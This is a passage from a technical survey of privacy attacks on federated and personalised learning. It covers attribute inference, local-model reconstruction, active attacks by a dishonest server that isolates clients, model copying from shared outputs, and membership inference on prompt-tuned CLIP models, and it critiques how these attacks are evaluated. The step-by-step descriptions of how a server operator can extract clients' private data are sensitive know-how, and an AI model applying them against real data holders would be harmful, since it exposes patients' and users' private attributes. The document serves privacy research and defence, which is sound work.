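The bound weakens quickly as the model gets worse. At E = 0.04 it guarantees only that the attack is right for at least 36% of patients, and at E = 0.0625 or above it guarantees nothing. It also guarantees nothing at E = 0.01 if smoking adds only 0.2 to the prediction. Patients may still be at risk in these cases, because the bound describes the worst case for the attacker. If the model's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the attack is right for about 89% of patients at E = 0.04 and about 99% at E = 0.01.

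### Recovering the model the client would have trained alone

The bound improves as E falls, and E is smallest for the client's optimal local model. Diana and colleagues' attacker therefore tries to recover that model before testing the two values for each record. (A large θ helps too, and the optimal local model doesn't always have one, so the bound supports this strategy without proving that it is the best.)

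For linear regression, an eavesdropper can recover a client's optimal local model with simple algebra. This is the model that the client's own training leaves unchanged. If the client uses all its data at every step, the change it makes to any other model depends in a fixed, linear way on how far that model is from the optimum. For example, a client training a one-parameter model might receive 1.0 and return 1.6 in one round, and receive 1.4 and return 1.8 in another. The change shrinks from 0.6 to 0.4 when the starting point rises by 0.4, so it reaches zero at 2.2, which is the optimal local model. Recovering a model with d parameters takes d + 1 observed rounds. Training on small batches adds random variation that makes the result less exact, but the attacker can compensate by observing more rounds.

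This shortcut does not work for neural networks. Driouich, Neglia and colleagues (2022), in *Local Model Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning and their Uses*, trained a second network to predict how the client would change any model it received. They then searched for a model that this network predicted the client would leave unchanged. They needed to observe only 100 of 1,000 rounds. In their passive attack on neural networks, Diana and colleagues simply used the last model the client returned.

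A dishonest operator can get much closer. After training has finished, the operator keeps sending the target models for another 10 or 50 rounds, each one a version of the model the target returned the round before instead of an average over all clients. Without other clients' updates mixed in, the target gradually trains its own optimal local model and sends it to the operator. Lyu and Chen had already isolated clients in a similar way. Diana and colleagues use Adam, a standard training method that adapts the step size for each parameter, to modify the model slightly before sending it back. This speeds up the overfitting and avoids sending the client an exact copy of its own model, which would be easy to spot.

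### What the attacks recovered

Diana and colleagues tested three federations, all of which trained a small neural network by federated averaging. Ten clients shared 15,982 census records from Louisiana, and 51 clients held 332,900 records from the 50 states and Puerto Rico. The model predicted income, and the attacker wanted each person's gender. In the third federation, two clients shared 1,339 medical records that come from a textbook, the model predicted charges, and the attacker wanted to know who smoked. These are the shares of correct guesses:

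| Attack | Louisiana | All states | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, passive | 60.4% | 55.0% | 87.3% |
| Gradient matching, passive, rounds chosen with hindsight | 71.4% | 56.1% | 91.1% |
| Model-based, passive | 75.3% | 55.8% | 95.9% |
| Model-based, 10 active rounds | 82.0% | 63.5% | 95.9% |
| Model-based, 50 active rounds | 94.3% | 78.1% | 96.8% |
| Model-based, with the true optimal local model | 94.3% | 78.3% | 96.8% |

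A gradient-matching attacker has to choose which rounds to use. The realistic version of the attack uses the rounds with the highest cosine similarity. The hindsight version uses the rounds that gave the most correct guesses, which no real attacker could know. On the Louisiana data, the passive model-based attack beats the realistic version by 15 points and the hindsight version by 4.

After fifty active rounds, the attack recovers about as much as it would with the true optimal local model. However, Diana and colleagues tuned the attack's settings over 50 trials and kept those that gave each client the lowest training loss. A real operator could hardly repeat the attack 50 times on the same hospital. The operator also couldn't compute that loss exactly without the missing column, and would have to rely on the hospital to report the loss.

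The Louisiana result depends heavily on how the researchers divided the records. They sorted people into two equal groups. One contained men with above-median incomes and women with below-median incomes, and the other contained the reverse. They then swapped 10% of each group into the other and gave each group to five clients. At each client, a single rule, either "high earners are men" or "high earners are women", is therefore right for about 90% of people. An attacker only has to find out which rule applies, and the client's optimal local model reveals this, whereas the two patterns largely cancel out in a global model. So the 94.3% accuracy is only about four points above what the rule alone would achieve. When the researchers varied the split, every attack became more accurate as the clients differed more. With identical clients, the passive model-based attack did slightly worse than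 gradient matching.

The medical figures are also less alarming than they look. Roughly four in five people in this dataset don't smoke, so always guessing "non-smoker" would be right about 80% of the time. Smokers also have much higher charges, so anyone with a rough idea of medical costs could identify many of them from their bills without access to the hospital's updates. Inferring a missing value from known ones is called imputation, and *Robust Privacy* cites several analyses of when attribute inference amounts to nothing more. A useful baseline would be the same attack using a model that wasn't trained on the client's data.

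The strongest evidence of leakage comes from the 51 clients with census records from real regions. The passive attack on these clients was barely better than guessing, but 50 rounds of the active attack raised accuracy to 78%. Clients with fewer records were more vulnerable to every attack, just as the smaller clusters were more vulnerable to membership inference. Gradient matching was close to chance for clients with more than 20,000 records.

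Recovering the local model helps an attacker only if that model fits individual people closely. When the researchers replaced the neural network with a linear model, the passive attack did as well as it would have with the true optimal local model, but it reached only 59% on the Louisiana data (this time split at random) and 57% across all states. A linear model with few inputs can't overfit much, and gender added little to its predictions.

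### Training with noise

Diana and colleagues repeated the attacks on clients that trained with differential privacy for single records, at a strict privacy budget of ε = 1. After 50 active rounds, attack accuracy was 57% on the census data from all states, compared with 78% without noise, and 71% on the Louisiana data, compared with 94%. The comparison is rough, because the figures with noise come from one randomly chosen client and the others are averages over all clients. With noise, the model-based attack also no longer always beat gradient matching. On the Louisiana data, its passive version was 49% accurate and gradient matching was 59% accurate.

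For the medical records, accuracy was still 94%, but this doesn't mean differential privacy failed. The model would learn from the other patients that smokers have higher charges, so a patient's bill gives an attacker the same clue whether or not the hospital trained on that patient's record.

### Why classification may be different

Diana and colleagues report that the ranking seemed to reverse in preliminary experiments on classification, where gradient matching did better than the model-based attack. They explain part of this with a linear model. Suppose the model classifies people as high or low earners, and being a man raises a person's score for "high earner". Filling in "man" then always gives the lower loss for a high earner, and "woman" for a low earner, whatever the person's job, age or education. The model-based attack therefore guesses that every high earner is a man and every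 low earner is a woman.

In regression, filling in "man" for someone with a good but not exceptional income may push the prediction too high, so "woman" gives the lower loss. Neural networks trained to classify the Louisiana data behaved much like the linear classifier. Diana and colleagues attributed this to unfairness in the models, which predicted a higher chance of being wealthy for men than for otherwise identical women.

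Earlier results from the same research group differ from this pattern. Driouich and colleagues attacked a classifier trained on Adult, an older census dataset, and recovered gender with 73.1% accuracy from their reconstructed local models, compared with 67.6% for gradient matching. About two-thirds of the people in the full Adult dataset are men, so guessing "man" every time would come close to 67.6%. The two studies used different data and different ways of approximating the local model, and how the attacks rank on classifiers remains open.

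### What changes when the models are personal

All of these experiments used federated averaging, so their implications for personalised methods can only be inferred. Jung and colleagues, for example, tested their cluster models for membership inference but not for attribute inference.

Some methods, such as Huang and colleagues', give the operator the clients' personalised models. A personalised model should be closer to the client's optimal local model than a global model is, so an operator who only watches might obtain some of what would otherwise require extra, dishonest rounds. In Zhang and colleagues' method, clients download one another's models, so another hospital could also run the attack if it had the incomplete records.

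How much more leaks would depend on how far the personalisation goes. If a client fine-tunes the global model for a single pass over its data, it gets roughly the model the passive attack already used. If it trains a personal model to fit its records very closely, it gets close to the optimal local model, with which the attack on the Louisiana data scored 94% rather than 75%. A sensible client stops well before that point to avoid overfitting. In methods such as Ditto, where the personal model never leaves the device, the operator sees only updates to the shared model.

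Personalisation would also make the active attack harder to detect. Under federated averaging, clients can check that they all received the same model. In *Flamingo* (2023), a secure aggregation protocol, each pair of clients can mix a digital fingerprint of the received model into the random numbers that mask their updates. If the two clients received different models, the masks don't cancel and the server's sum is useless. In the *NOMAI* protocol (2026), the groups of participants that carry out the computation compare the models they received and abort if these differ. Either check would stop an operator who singled out one hospital, but it would also stop an honest operator who sends each hospital its own model, so a personalised federation can't use the checks unchanged. Clients in the same cluster could still compare models, but a client alone in its cluster could not.

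A hospital could also check how well the received model fits its own patients. An unusually good fit would be suspicious under federated averaging, because the averaged model normally fits a hospital's patients less well than the model the hospital has just trained, but personalisation is meant to produce a good fit.

### Inferring a trait of the whole client

Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2023) also note in *PPA* that personalised federations send clients different models by design, which would help hide the attack they propose, preference profiling. In this attack, the operator infers which category makes up most of a client's data, such as the kind of goods a shop sells most, rather than filling in a missing column.

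A model trained on thousands of pictures of food barely changes when trained on a few more, but it changes a lot when trained on a category it has rarely seen. The operator therefore retrains the client's model briefly on public pictures from each category separately and measures how far the parameters move. The category that moves them least is probably the client's most common one. An attack model, trained on shadow models whose most common category the operator knows, makes the final guess. To strengthen the signal, the operator averages the target's model with a few from clients with the opposite preference, sends the target the result, and measures how the next round of local training changes it.

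With ten clients, 4,000 pictures per client and 150 public pictures per category, the attack identified a client's most common category 89% of the time on MNIST and 97% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%. It identified a simulated shop's best-selling category 78% of the time, and the most common facial expression in a client's photographs 88% of the time. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an operator could use the expressions to judge a user's personality, but their experiment can't show this because the faces come from a public collection of many different people. With differential privacy at ε = 1.21, the attack was still 57% accurate on CIFAR-10, while the trained model's accuracy fell from 80% to 55%.

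The attacker in this case needs only some public pictures and none of the client's records. The attack reveals one fact about the client, not one fact about each person in its data. For example, a hospital's most common diagnosis may not be secret, but whether a particular patient smokes is private. Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, argues that inferring a general property of a training set poses little risk to individuals, except where a client, such as a phone, holds data about only one or a few people.

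Diana and colleagues' attack would not suit such a phone. If all the records on it belong to one non-smoker, the smoking column never varies, and training on the phone can't separate the effect of smoking from the model's constant term, so the local model has no meaningful weight θ for the attacker to exploit. Diana and colleagues' proof for linear models excludes this case by assuming that the client's data vary enough to determine every weight.

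Secure aggregation and anonymity only partly protect a client against attacks that infer its traits. Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, found that even a passive observer can often attribute confidential information to a particular client when the server sees only sums of the clients' updates. The attack in *IntraShuffler* (2026) infers coarse properties of clients' data from their updates, even after the clients add noise and a shuffling step removes their identities. *RESFL* (2025), a fairness method, includes a related test in which probes guess a sensitive attribute from features of the updates.

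In speech recognition on phones, the trait belongs to the phone's owner. Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues (2025), in *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models*, assumed that each phone fine-tunes a speech model on one recording of its owner and returns the result. Their attacker does the same with public recordings of people whose traits are known, then summarises each fine-tuned model by the average, spread, minimum and maximum of each block of parameters. The attacker assigns the owner to the group whose typical summary is closest to that of the owner's model.

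Across three speech models, this method distinguished speakers aged 18 to 24 from those aged 35 to 44 with 94% to 100% accuracy, and native from non-native English speakers with 80% to 100% accuracy. Accuracy was 59% to 81% for a speech disorder and 46% to 64% for gender, where 50% is chance. Some of these tests were small. The age test used 70 men, and the speech disorder test used 15 speakers.

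Al-Ali and colleagues suspect that the attack works best on traits that were rare in the models' original training data, because an unfamiliar voice causes larger and more distinctive changes. Those data included many men and women but few foreign accents. When the researchers trained one of the models further on 137 recordings with ten accents, the attack's accuracy on those accents fell from at least 90% to at most 20%. For five accents that the extra recordings did not include, at least 81% of the attacker's identifications were still correct.

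## Sharing only part of the model: personal layers that stay on the device

Most of the attacks on updates described so far need the client to return its whole model. With partial sharing, the server's operator never receives a complete personal model. The protection this gives people depends on what the shared parameters reveal about the data and about the parameters that stay on the device.

### How FedPer splits a network

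The best-known version is FedPer, which Arivazhagan, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Federated Learning with Personalization Layers*. In a neural network that classifies images, the early layers pick out general features, and the last layers turn those features into an answer. FedPer averages the early layers across clients and leaves the last ones on each device. These personal layers start with random weights and train together with the shared layers in every round.

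Personal layers can be necessary when people label the same data differently, because a single model with no information about the user can't be right for all of them. Arivazhagan and colleagues tested this on Flickr photographs, each scored from 1 to 5 by five people, whose scores often differed. With 30 users as clients, one of the networks trained by federated averaging did about as well as random guessing, while FedPer learned individual tastes. FedPer also did better on CIFAR-10 when ten clients each held pictures from only four categories, and its accuracy varied less from client to client, which is a gain in client fairness. The advantage shrank as the clients' data became more alike.

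Arivazhagan and colleagues also tested whether the shared layers contributed to accuracy by replacing them with a simple linear layer. Accuracy fell on CIFAR-100, the version of the dataset with 100 categories. The shared layers had therefore learned something useful from the clients' pictures, so the uploads carry information about those pictures.

The FedPer paper presents the method as a remedy for dissimilar data and includes no privacy tests. FedPer is still a standard baseline, for example in *Evaluating Federated Learning for Cross-Country Mood Inference from Smartphone Sensing Data* (2026).

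### What the uploads revealed about phone users

Jourdan, Boutet and Frindel (2021), in *Privacy Assessment of Federated Learning using Private Personalized Layers*, ran an early test of whether FedPer protects users' privacy. They used two sets of motion-sensor recordings, MotionSense with 24 people and MobiAct with 58, who carried a phone in a front pocket while they walked, jogged, climbed stairs, sat or stood. The model was trained to recognise the activity. Clients shared its two lower layers and kept the upper layers on their devices. The attacker was the server's operator, who wanted to learn each user's gender and whether their body mass index was above 25, the threshold for being overweight.

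For gender, the attack ran as follows:

1. Users train on 80% of their data and send their updates.
2. The operator averages only the women's updates and sends the result to everyone.
3. Users train this model on the remaining 20% of their data and return it.
4. The operator trains a random forest, a classifier in which 1,000 decision trees vote, on four-fifths of the returned updates and uses it to guess the gender behind the rest.

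A model built from women's data probably needs less correction on a woman's phone than on a man's, which would make women's and men's updates easier to tell apart. To carry out the attack, the operator must already know the gender of most users. It must also depart from the protocol in step 2, which an honest-but-curious server would not do.

When clients shared the whole network, the attack identified gender on MotionSense about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. FedPer lowered the accuracy of the attacks by 10% to 20%, depending on the dataset and the attribute. The operator would still correctly infer the gender of about 70% to 80% of MotionSense users. The attacks also became more accurate the longer clients trained locally, which Jourdan and colleagues attributed to overfitting.

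The researchers compared FedPer with full sharing in which each client added random noise to its update. The noise lowered attack accuracy by at most 12% and cut activity recognition accuracy by 10% on MotionSense and 6% on MobiAct. FedPer improved activity recognition by 1% and 7% respectively. In these results FedPer did better on both privacy and accuracy, but the researchers tried only one noise level and did not report a privacy budget. The comparison therefore can't show how FedPer would perform against noise tuned to give a stated privacy guarantee.

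The membership test tried to identify which users had taken part in training, rather than which single records had been used. Half of the users trained in an ordinary round, the server averaged their updates, and then all users trained the averaged model on data they had held back. A random forest used the updates from this second step to predict who had taken part in the first round. Under FedPer, its accuracy on MotionSense was close to 50%, which is chance.

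This result is encouraging but weak. With 24 users, one wrong guess shifts the accuracy by about four points, and a random forest trained on about 20 examples is not a strong attacker. The test is also artificial for a server's operator, who receives each update separately and so already knows who took part. A more useful test would measure whether an attacker can tell if a particular recording was in a user's training data. *CRIP* (2026) comes closer to this, with a membership attack that used the features computed by shared layers. The attack reached an AUC of only 0.53, though a few records could still be exposed despite this low average.

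Jourdan and colleagues attacked only the uploads, not the finished personal model, which combines the shared layers with layers trained on one person's data alone. That combination should fit the owner's recordings most closely, so it is the most likely to reveal them.

### Recovering the hidden parameters

Personal parameters can leak information even if they never leave the device. Clients train the shared and personal parts together, and the update to each part depends on the current values of the other. The uploaded update therefore contains information about the personal parameters.

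London (2020) proved in *PAC Identifiability in Federated Personalization* that this evidence can be enough to reconstruct a user's hidden model. His example is a recommender system in which every item i, such as a song, has a list of numbers vᵢ that all clients share. Every user has a list u of the same length, which never leaves the phone. The phone predicts that the user likes the song if u · vᵢ (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results) is positive.

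PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory. London calls a client PAC identifiable if, for any ε and δ between 0 and 1, the server can, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce an estimate û whose predictions differ from those of the hidden model u on at most a share ε of all items, using a number of exchanges that grows only polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ. Here ε is an error rate, not a privacy budget. If the hidden model is wrong about a share η of the user's real preferences, the estimate is wrong about at most η + ε of them, so a more accurate recommender lets the server infer those preferences more accurately.

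In London's attack, the server sends a fake model in which every vᵢ is zero. The client's list u then doesn't change during training, and the change to each rated song's list is a positive multiple of u if the user liked the song and a negative multiple if not.

For example, suppose u = (2, −1) and the user has liked one song and disliked nine. With a common loss function and a learning rate of 1, the liked song's list changes by (1, −0.5) and each disliked song's list changes by (−1, 0.5). The ten changes add up to (−8, 4). London assumes that users like fewer than half of the songs they rate, so the operator knows to flip the sign of the total, which gives (8, −4), or four times u. Multiplying u by a positive number never changes the sign of u · vᵢ, so the estimate makes the same prediction as the hidden model for every song in the catalogue. The operator can also work out the ratings,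 because the liked song's change has the opposite sign to the other nine.

When each exchange uses a random batch of B rated songs, the batches might happen to contain mostly liked ones, and the sign would come out wrong. London's first theorem gives the number of exchanges T that makes this sufficiently unlikely:

T ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / (B · (1 − 2p)²)

where p is the share of rated songs that the user likes. At this point the reconstruction of the predictions is perfect (ε = 0) with probability at least 1 − δ. With batches of 10 and δ = 0.01, two exchanges are enough for a user who likes 10% of songs, and 24 are enough for one who likes 40%. People with narrow tastes are the easiest to identify, and London points out that distinctive preferences may reveal very specific things about them.

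He also proved that the attack still works when the client adds random noise to each upload. The noise averages out over repeated exchanges, and doubling it roughly quadruples the number of exchanges the server needs. But under the usual accounting, the privacy loss also adds up with each noisy message. A client that stopped replying once its total privacy loss reached a fixed limit would restrict how far the server could average the noise away.

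London's result applies to a linear recommender and a dishonest server. It doesn't show that the operator could recover FedPer's personal layers, because no such simple formula connects a deep network's personal layers to the upload. London describes the attack as a theoretical construction that a client could easily detect, since a model full of zeros stands out, and says that cryptographic aggregation may already prevent it. Checking that all clients received the same model, as *Flamingo* does, also suits partial sharing better than most kinds of personalisation, because the shared part is meant to be identical for everyone.

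The order of training also matters. *Private Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Extracting Vaccine Adverse Event Mentions* (2021) proves that federated fine-tuning is not PAC identifiable. Ordinary fine-tuning starts after the federated rounds end, so nothing a client has sent depends on its personal parameters. In FedPer, clients train their personal layers in every round, so their uploads depend on those layers.

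### How much protection a smaller share buys

Reconstructing training data should be harder if an attacker sees only part of an update. Sha, Zhou and colleagues (2026) quantify this in *Decentralized Federated Learning by Partial Message Exchange*. They study federations without a server, in which each device sends its neighbours a random selection of its parameters. The attacker is an honest-but-curious neighbour who tries to reconstruct the training data from these messages.

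The key quantity is ρ, the share of the data-sensitive information that the attacker sees:

ρ = ‖D·J‖² / ‖J‖²

J is a table of how strongly each parameter in the updates reacts to small changes in the training data, and D keeps only the rows for parameters that the device sent. The lower bound on the reconstruction error then has the form

error ≳ σ · √( d / (ρ · M) )

where d is the number of values to reconstruct, M measures the information in the complete messages, and σ is the attacker's uncertainty about what it observes. Compared with complete messages, the lower bound rises by a factor of 1/√ρ. If the attacker sees a quarter of the information, the smallest achievable error doubles.

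Since ρ measures information, it can differ greatly from the share of parameters sent. When a device sends a random 1% of its parameters, ρ is about 0.01 on average and the bound rises tenfold. FedPer always sends the same layers, which may be the ones that react most to the data. If those layers carried 81% of the sensitive information, the bound would rise by only 11%.

The bound also does not give the actual size of the error, because the symbol ≳ leaves out an unknown constant. Doubling a very small error may therefore still leave a recognisable photograph. If the attacker's uncertainty σ is zero, the bound is zero too, however little the device sends. Sha and colleagues took the formula for complete messages from earlier work and replaced M with ρ·M, so any weakness in that formula also affects their result. The result covers reconstruction but does not limit membership inference.

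An experiment in *SelectiveShield* (Li, Yan and Liu, 2025) fits the distinction between how many parameters clients share and how much information those parameters reveal. In this method, clients encrypt the parameters that are sensitive for many of them, keep those that are sensitive only for themselves, and add noise to the rest. To test encryption and withholding without the noise, the researchers switched it off and ran an attack that infers which categories occur in a client's data. The attack was always right when no parameters were hidden, meaning encrypted or withheld. It was right 90% of the time when clients hid about 3% of the parameters, and 40% of the time when they hid about 6%. Hiding 42% gave the same 40%, so most of the benefit came from hiding the few most sensitive parameters. All the scores are multiples of 10%, which suggests a very small test, and the design does not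 separate the effect of withholding from that of encryption.

An operator who chooses the network's design can also recover clients' data when they share only a small part of the model. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) studies image models in which clients train and send only a small set of added parameters. In its attack, the server follows the training protocol but prescribes an architecture with some trainable parameters that encode the position of each image patch. These position parameters made the clients' images easier to recover without lowering the model's accuracy, so clients would have no obvious reason to refuse them.

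### Copying a model from its outputs

Some methods go further and share no parameters. All clients hold the same unlabelled public pictures. In each round, every client sends the server its model's raw category scores for each picture. The server averages the scores across clients, and each client trains its own model to match both the averages and the labels on its private data.

Wan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning*, showed that an honest-but-curious server operator can use these scores to train a copy of a client's private model without knowing the model's design or the private data. For each public picture, the operator averages the client's scores from the last four rounds, weighting recent rounds slightly more, and trains a new network to reproduce the averages. Using four rounds instead of only the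 latest raised the copy's accuracy from 68.99% to 71.25% in one setting.

In that setting, ten clients held photographs of house numbers. These are the accuracies of one client's model and the server's copy on other house numbers:

| How clients shared their outputs | Client's model | Server's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Public pictures are also house numbers | 71.11% | 71.25% |
| Public pictures are unrelated photographs | 53.57% | 53.78% |
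| Clients share outputs only once | 63.41% | 62.49% |
| Clients add Gaussian noise to the scores | 65.89% | 65.61% |
| Clients add Laplace noise to the scores | 65.22% | 67.64% |

The copy does about as well as the original in every row. The protective measures mostly make the client's own model worse, and the copy gets worse with it. The same is true of the defence Wan and colleagues propose, which concentrates the noise on the category score where it disrupts the copying most. At the setting that held the copy to 61% accuracy, the client's own model lost about 12 points, which puts it at about 59%.

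However, equal accuracy doesn't prove that the copy captures anything specific to the client. All ten clients in these tests held similar pictures and learned from the same averaged scores, so their models were probably much alike. A network trained on the averaged scores alone might have done as well, and comparing it with the copy would show how much the operator learned from this one client. When the researchers gave clients less similar data, the copy still matched the client's accuracy at recognising house numbers (64.02% against 63.99%), but they didn't measure how often the two models gave the same answer.

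The attack also copies a model's behaviour, but Wan and colleagues did not test whether the copy exposes the people in the training data. They warn that an attacker could use it as a starting point for membership inference. An operator with incomplete records could also attempt attribute inference by trying each possible value of a missing attribute on the copy, as in the attacks on regression models. The copy would probably be worse than the original for both, because it was trained only on the client's outputs for public pictures, not for the private ones.

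### Adding noise to the shared part

Withholding parameters guarantees that the server and the other clients do not receive them, so nobody else can run the complete personal model without first rebuilding or copying it. But it does not limit what can be learned from the messages the device still sends. In London's recommender, for example, a song's numbers change only if the user has rated that song. A single rating therefore produces an upload that would have been impossible without it, and no finite privacy budget can cover such an upload.

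Clients can obtain a privacy budget by adding noise to the part of the model they share, provided the noise also covers the songs they haven't rated. Partial sharing requires less noise, because the personal layers never leave the device. *Private Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Extracting Vaccine Adverse Event Mentions* found that noise added by each client could severely damage the global model's accuracy, and that personalisation recovered much of the loss. However, noise often reduces accuracy more for small groups than for large ones.

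Such a guarantee covers only what the client sends. Personal layers trained without noise can still leak their training data through the finished model's answers. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Prompt Tuning under Data Heterogeneity* (2026) identifies these answers as a stronger source of leakage than the uploads.

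## Personalised prompts for an image-and-text model: safe uploads, revealing answers

Federated prompt tuning allows a direct comparison of leakage through uploads and leakage through answers, because one study attacked both.

### Training a prompt instead of a network

CLIP is a widely used model with two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that does the same for text. The two lists are similar when the text describes the picture. To identify a cat's breed, a user can write one description per breed, such as "a photo of a Siamese", and pick the description whose list is closest to the picture's.

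Accuracy depends on the wording. Prompt tuning replaces the words "a photo of a" with vectors, which are lists of numbers that needn't correspond to any real word, and adjusts them by training. Both networks stay fixed. The model gives category c the probability

q(c | x) = exp(sim(g(x), f(P, c)) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(g(x), f(P, j)) / τ)

where g(x) is the list for picture x, f(P, c) is the list for prompt P followed by the name of category c, sim is cosine similarity, and τ sets how strongly the model favours the closest description.

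In the federated version, clients train the prompt on their own data and the server averages the trained prompts. *FedPrompt* (2022) was an early example for language models. A prompt of 16 vectors with 512 numbers each has only 8,192 numbers in total, so it takes little bandwidth to send. Later methods share only part of the prompt and keep the rest private.

FedSEPT, the method in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Prompt Tuning under Data Heterogeneity*, gives each client four prompts of the form

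Pₘ = Aₘ · B₀ + R

Aₘ is a small table of 256 numbers that the client trains and sends. B₀ is a fixed public table that expands Aₘ to the size of a full prompt. R is a private correction of 8,192 numbers. The client trains and keeps R, along with a small network that sets the weight of each prompt for each picture. In total, the client shares 1,024 numbers and keeps more than eight times as many.

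In every training step, the client caps each record's influence on the shared A tables and adds random noise to the tables' update. It trains the private parts without noise.

The researchers ran their attacks on OxfordPets, a set of photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds, which they divided among ten clients with no breed shared between them. With a privacy budget of ε = 1, a client's model recognised 97.56% of new photographs of the client's own breeds and 83.95% of the other clients' breeds. Without R, which has no noise, the first figure fell to 74.89%, so R provides much of the personalisation.

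### Attacks on the uploads

The first attacker saw only the uploads. For each one, it computed summary statistics, such as the overall size of the values, their spread and their change since earlier rounds. A logistic regression, a simple classifier, then used these statistics to judge whether a photograph was in the client's training data. With noise, the attack did no better than guessing. Its final AUC was between 0.449 and 0.502, depending on the privacy budget.

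This is weak evidence that the uploads are safe, because none of these statistics depends on the photograph. Two photographs tested against the same uploads get the same score, even if the client trained on only one of them. A stronger attacker would compute the gradient the photograph produces and compare it with the upload.

The researchers also tried gradient inversion on four clients with four photographs each. The server's operator sees the shared parameters θ before and after local training and estimates the gradient as

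ĝ = −(θ_after − θ_before) / η

where η is the learning rate. The attacker then looks for an image whose gradient matches ĝ. The researchers compared FedSEPT with PromptFL, in which all clients share one prompt, and with five personalised methods. They added noise to whatever each method uploads. The table shows how often the reconstruction fell into the same category as the original, and how similar CLIP's lists for the two images were (1 means identical in direction):

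| Method | Same category, no noise | Same category, ε = 1 | Similarity, no noise | Similarity, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptFL | 75% | 6% | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| FedPGP | 40% | 6% | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| FedOTP | 94% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| FedPHA | 50% | 13% | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| pFedMoAP | 88% | 31% | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| DP-FPL | 94% | 19% | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| FedSEPT | 94% | 0% | 0.53 | −0.01 |

Noise removed most of the leakage for every method. With 16 photographs, the difference between 0% and 6% is one photograph, so the methods' ranking under noise means little.

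Even without noise, the attack did not recover the photographs. All the reconstructions averaged between 8.7 and 9.6 decibels in peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of pixel accuracy. A plain grey rectangle would score higher, at 10.8, against a photograph whose pixel values were spread evenly from black to white. The attack did reveal the kind of animal in the picture. But this result may overstate the leakage, because matching a gradient requires a category label, and an attacker who already had the right label would easily produce an image that the model puts in that category.

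Other attacks extract more information from prompts. *Leveraging Soft Prompts for Privacy Attacks in Federated Prompt Tuning* (Nguyen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious server that sends clients crafted prompts and infers membership from how the clients change them. *Your Prompts Are Not Safe* proposes a way to measure membership leakage from the prompt vectors alone, without querying the model.

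Differential privacy should limit these attacks too, because it applies to any analysis of the uploads. But FedSEPT's proof wrongly assumes that one record affects only its own capped contribution to a training step. The contributions to A also depend on the current R, which earlier records have shaped without noise. Adding one photograph can therefore alter the contributions of all 32 photographs in a later batch, while the noise is scaled to hide a change in only one. A single photograph probably changes R very little, so the uploads may be well protected in practice, but the proof doesn't establish the stated privacy budget.

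### Querying the personalised model

The second attacker also queried the client's finished model, as a customer could if the client offered it as a service. For each photograph, this attacker recorded the model's highest confidence, its lead over the second choice, the probability it gave the right breed and similar figures. The attack's AUC was 0.947 without noise and between 0.552 and 0.579 with noise, for privacy budgets from 0.25 to 1.

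The formal guarantee covers only the uploaded tables, so it can't explain this drop. R influences every answer, and the client trains it without noise in both cases. Noisy A tables also change the model's confidence, which may have made the figures the attacker relied on less informative. With different data or longer local training, the leakage through R could return without contradicting the theorem.

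To protect the answers, noise has to cover every part of the model trained on the data. Tran, Milanova and Patterson (2026), in *Improving Parameter-Efficient Federated Learning with Differentially Private Refactorization*, do this for a global language model. A trusted server adds noise when it combines the clients' updates, and the released model contains nothing else trained on their data. Three membership attacks on the model did no better than guessing at any privacy budget tested. But the model has no personal part, and a personal part with its own noise would have to be trained on one client's records alone.

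### Photographs or breeds?

Both the 0.947 and the lower figures for the FedSEPT attacks are also hard to interpret because the non-members were photographs from other clients, who own different breeds. An attacker could score well by recognising which breeds the client owns, without detecting any photograph from its training data.

The accuracy figures show how large this effect could be. Suppose an attacker guesses "member" whenever the model names the right breed. On new photographs, the model is right 97.56% of the time for the client's own breeds and 83.95% for the others. If we treat the first group as members and the second as non-members, the attacker's AUC is

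0.5 + (0.9756 − 0.8395) / 2 = 0.568

although the client trained on none of these photographs. This is within the range that the researchers measured with noise, so breed ownership alone could account for everything the attack still detected.

The effect is larger for models that fit their clients more narrowly. FedPHA, another personalised method, recognised 98.98% of a client's own breeds and 19.60% of the others, also at ε = 1, so the same rule would give an AUC of 0.897. An AUC near 0.95 without noise could therefore also come largely from breeds, especially since the attacker used the model's confidence as well as its answers.

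Recognising a client's breeds still reveals something about the client, as in the preference profiling that Zhou and colleagues studied.

### What a clean test requires

In *HE-OFT*, Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü (2026) found a similar problem in one of their own tests. Clients in their system fine-tune a classifier together and query it while it stays encrypted. On Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions in 77 categories, guessing "member" whenever the classifier was right gave an AUC of 0.72. But the researchers had held back at least one example of every category a client had, so rare categories were more common among the non-members than in the training data. This separated the two groups for a reason unrelated to membership.

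Kanpak and colleagues avoided the problem by using LiRA, whose shadow models account for how difficult each record is. They built 64 shadow federations in which each client trained on half of its own examples. The attack's AUC was between 0.49 and 0.53 on three text tasks, even though they gave the attacker the decrypted classifier.

The attack found leakage when Kanpak and colleagues ran it on a version that also shared and published the clients' adapters (small trained additions to the network). Its AUC was 0.579 on Banking77 and 0.690 on CIFAR-100, where it identified 7.2% to 8.5% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members.

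For the pet photographs, a clean test would hold back a random sample of each client's own breeds before training and use those images as non-members. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that without properly sampled non-members, nobody can tell how well any membership attack works in practice. The problem is common. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) separated members from non-members in eight published test sets better than the leading attacks did, without looking at any model.

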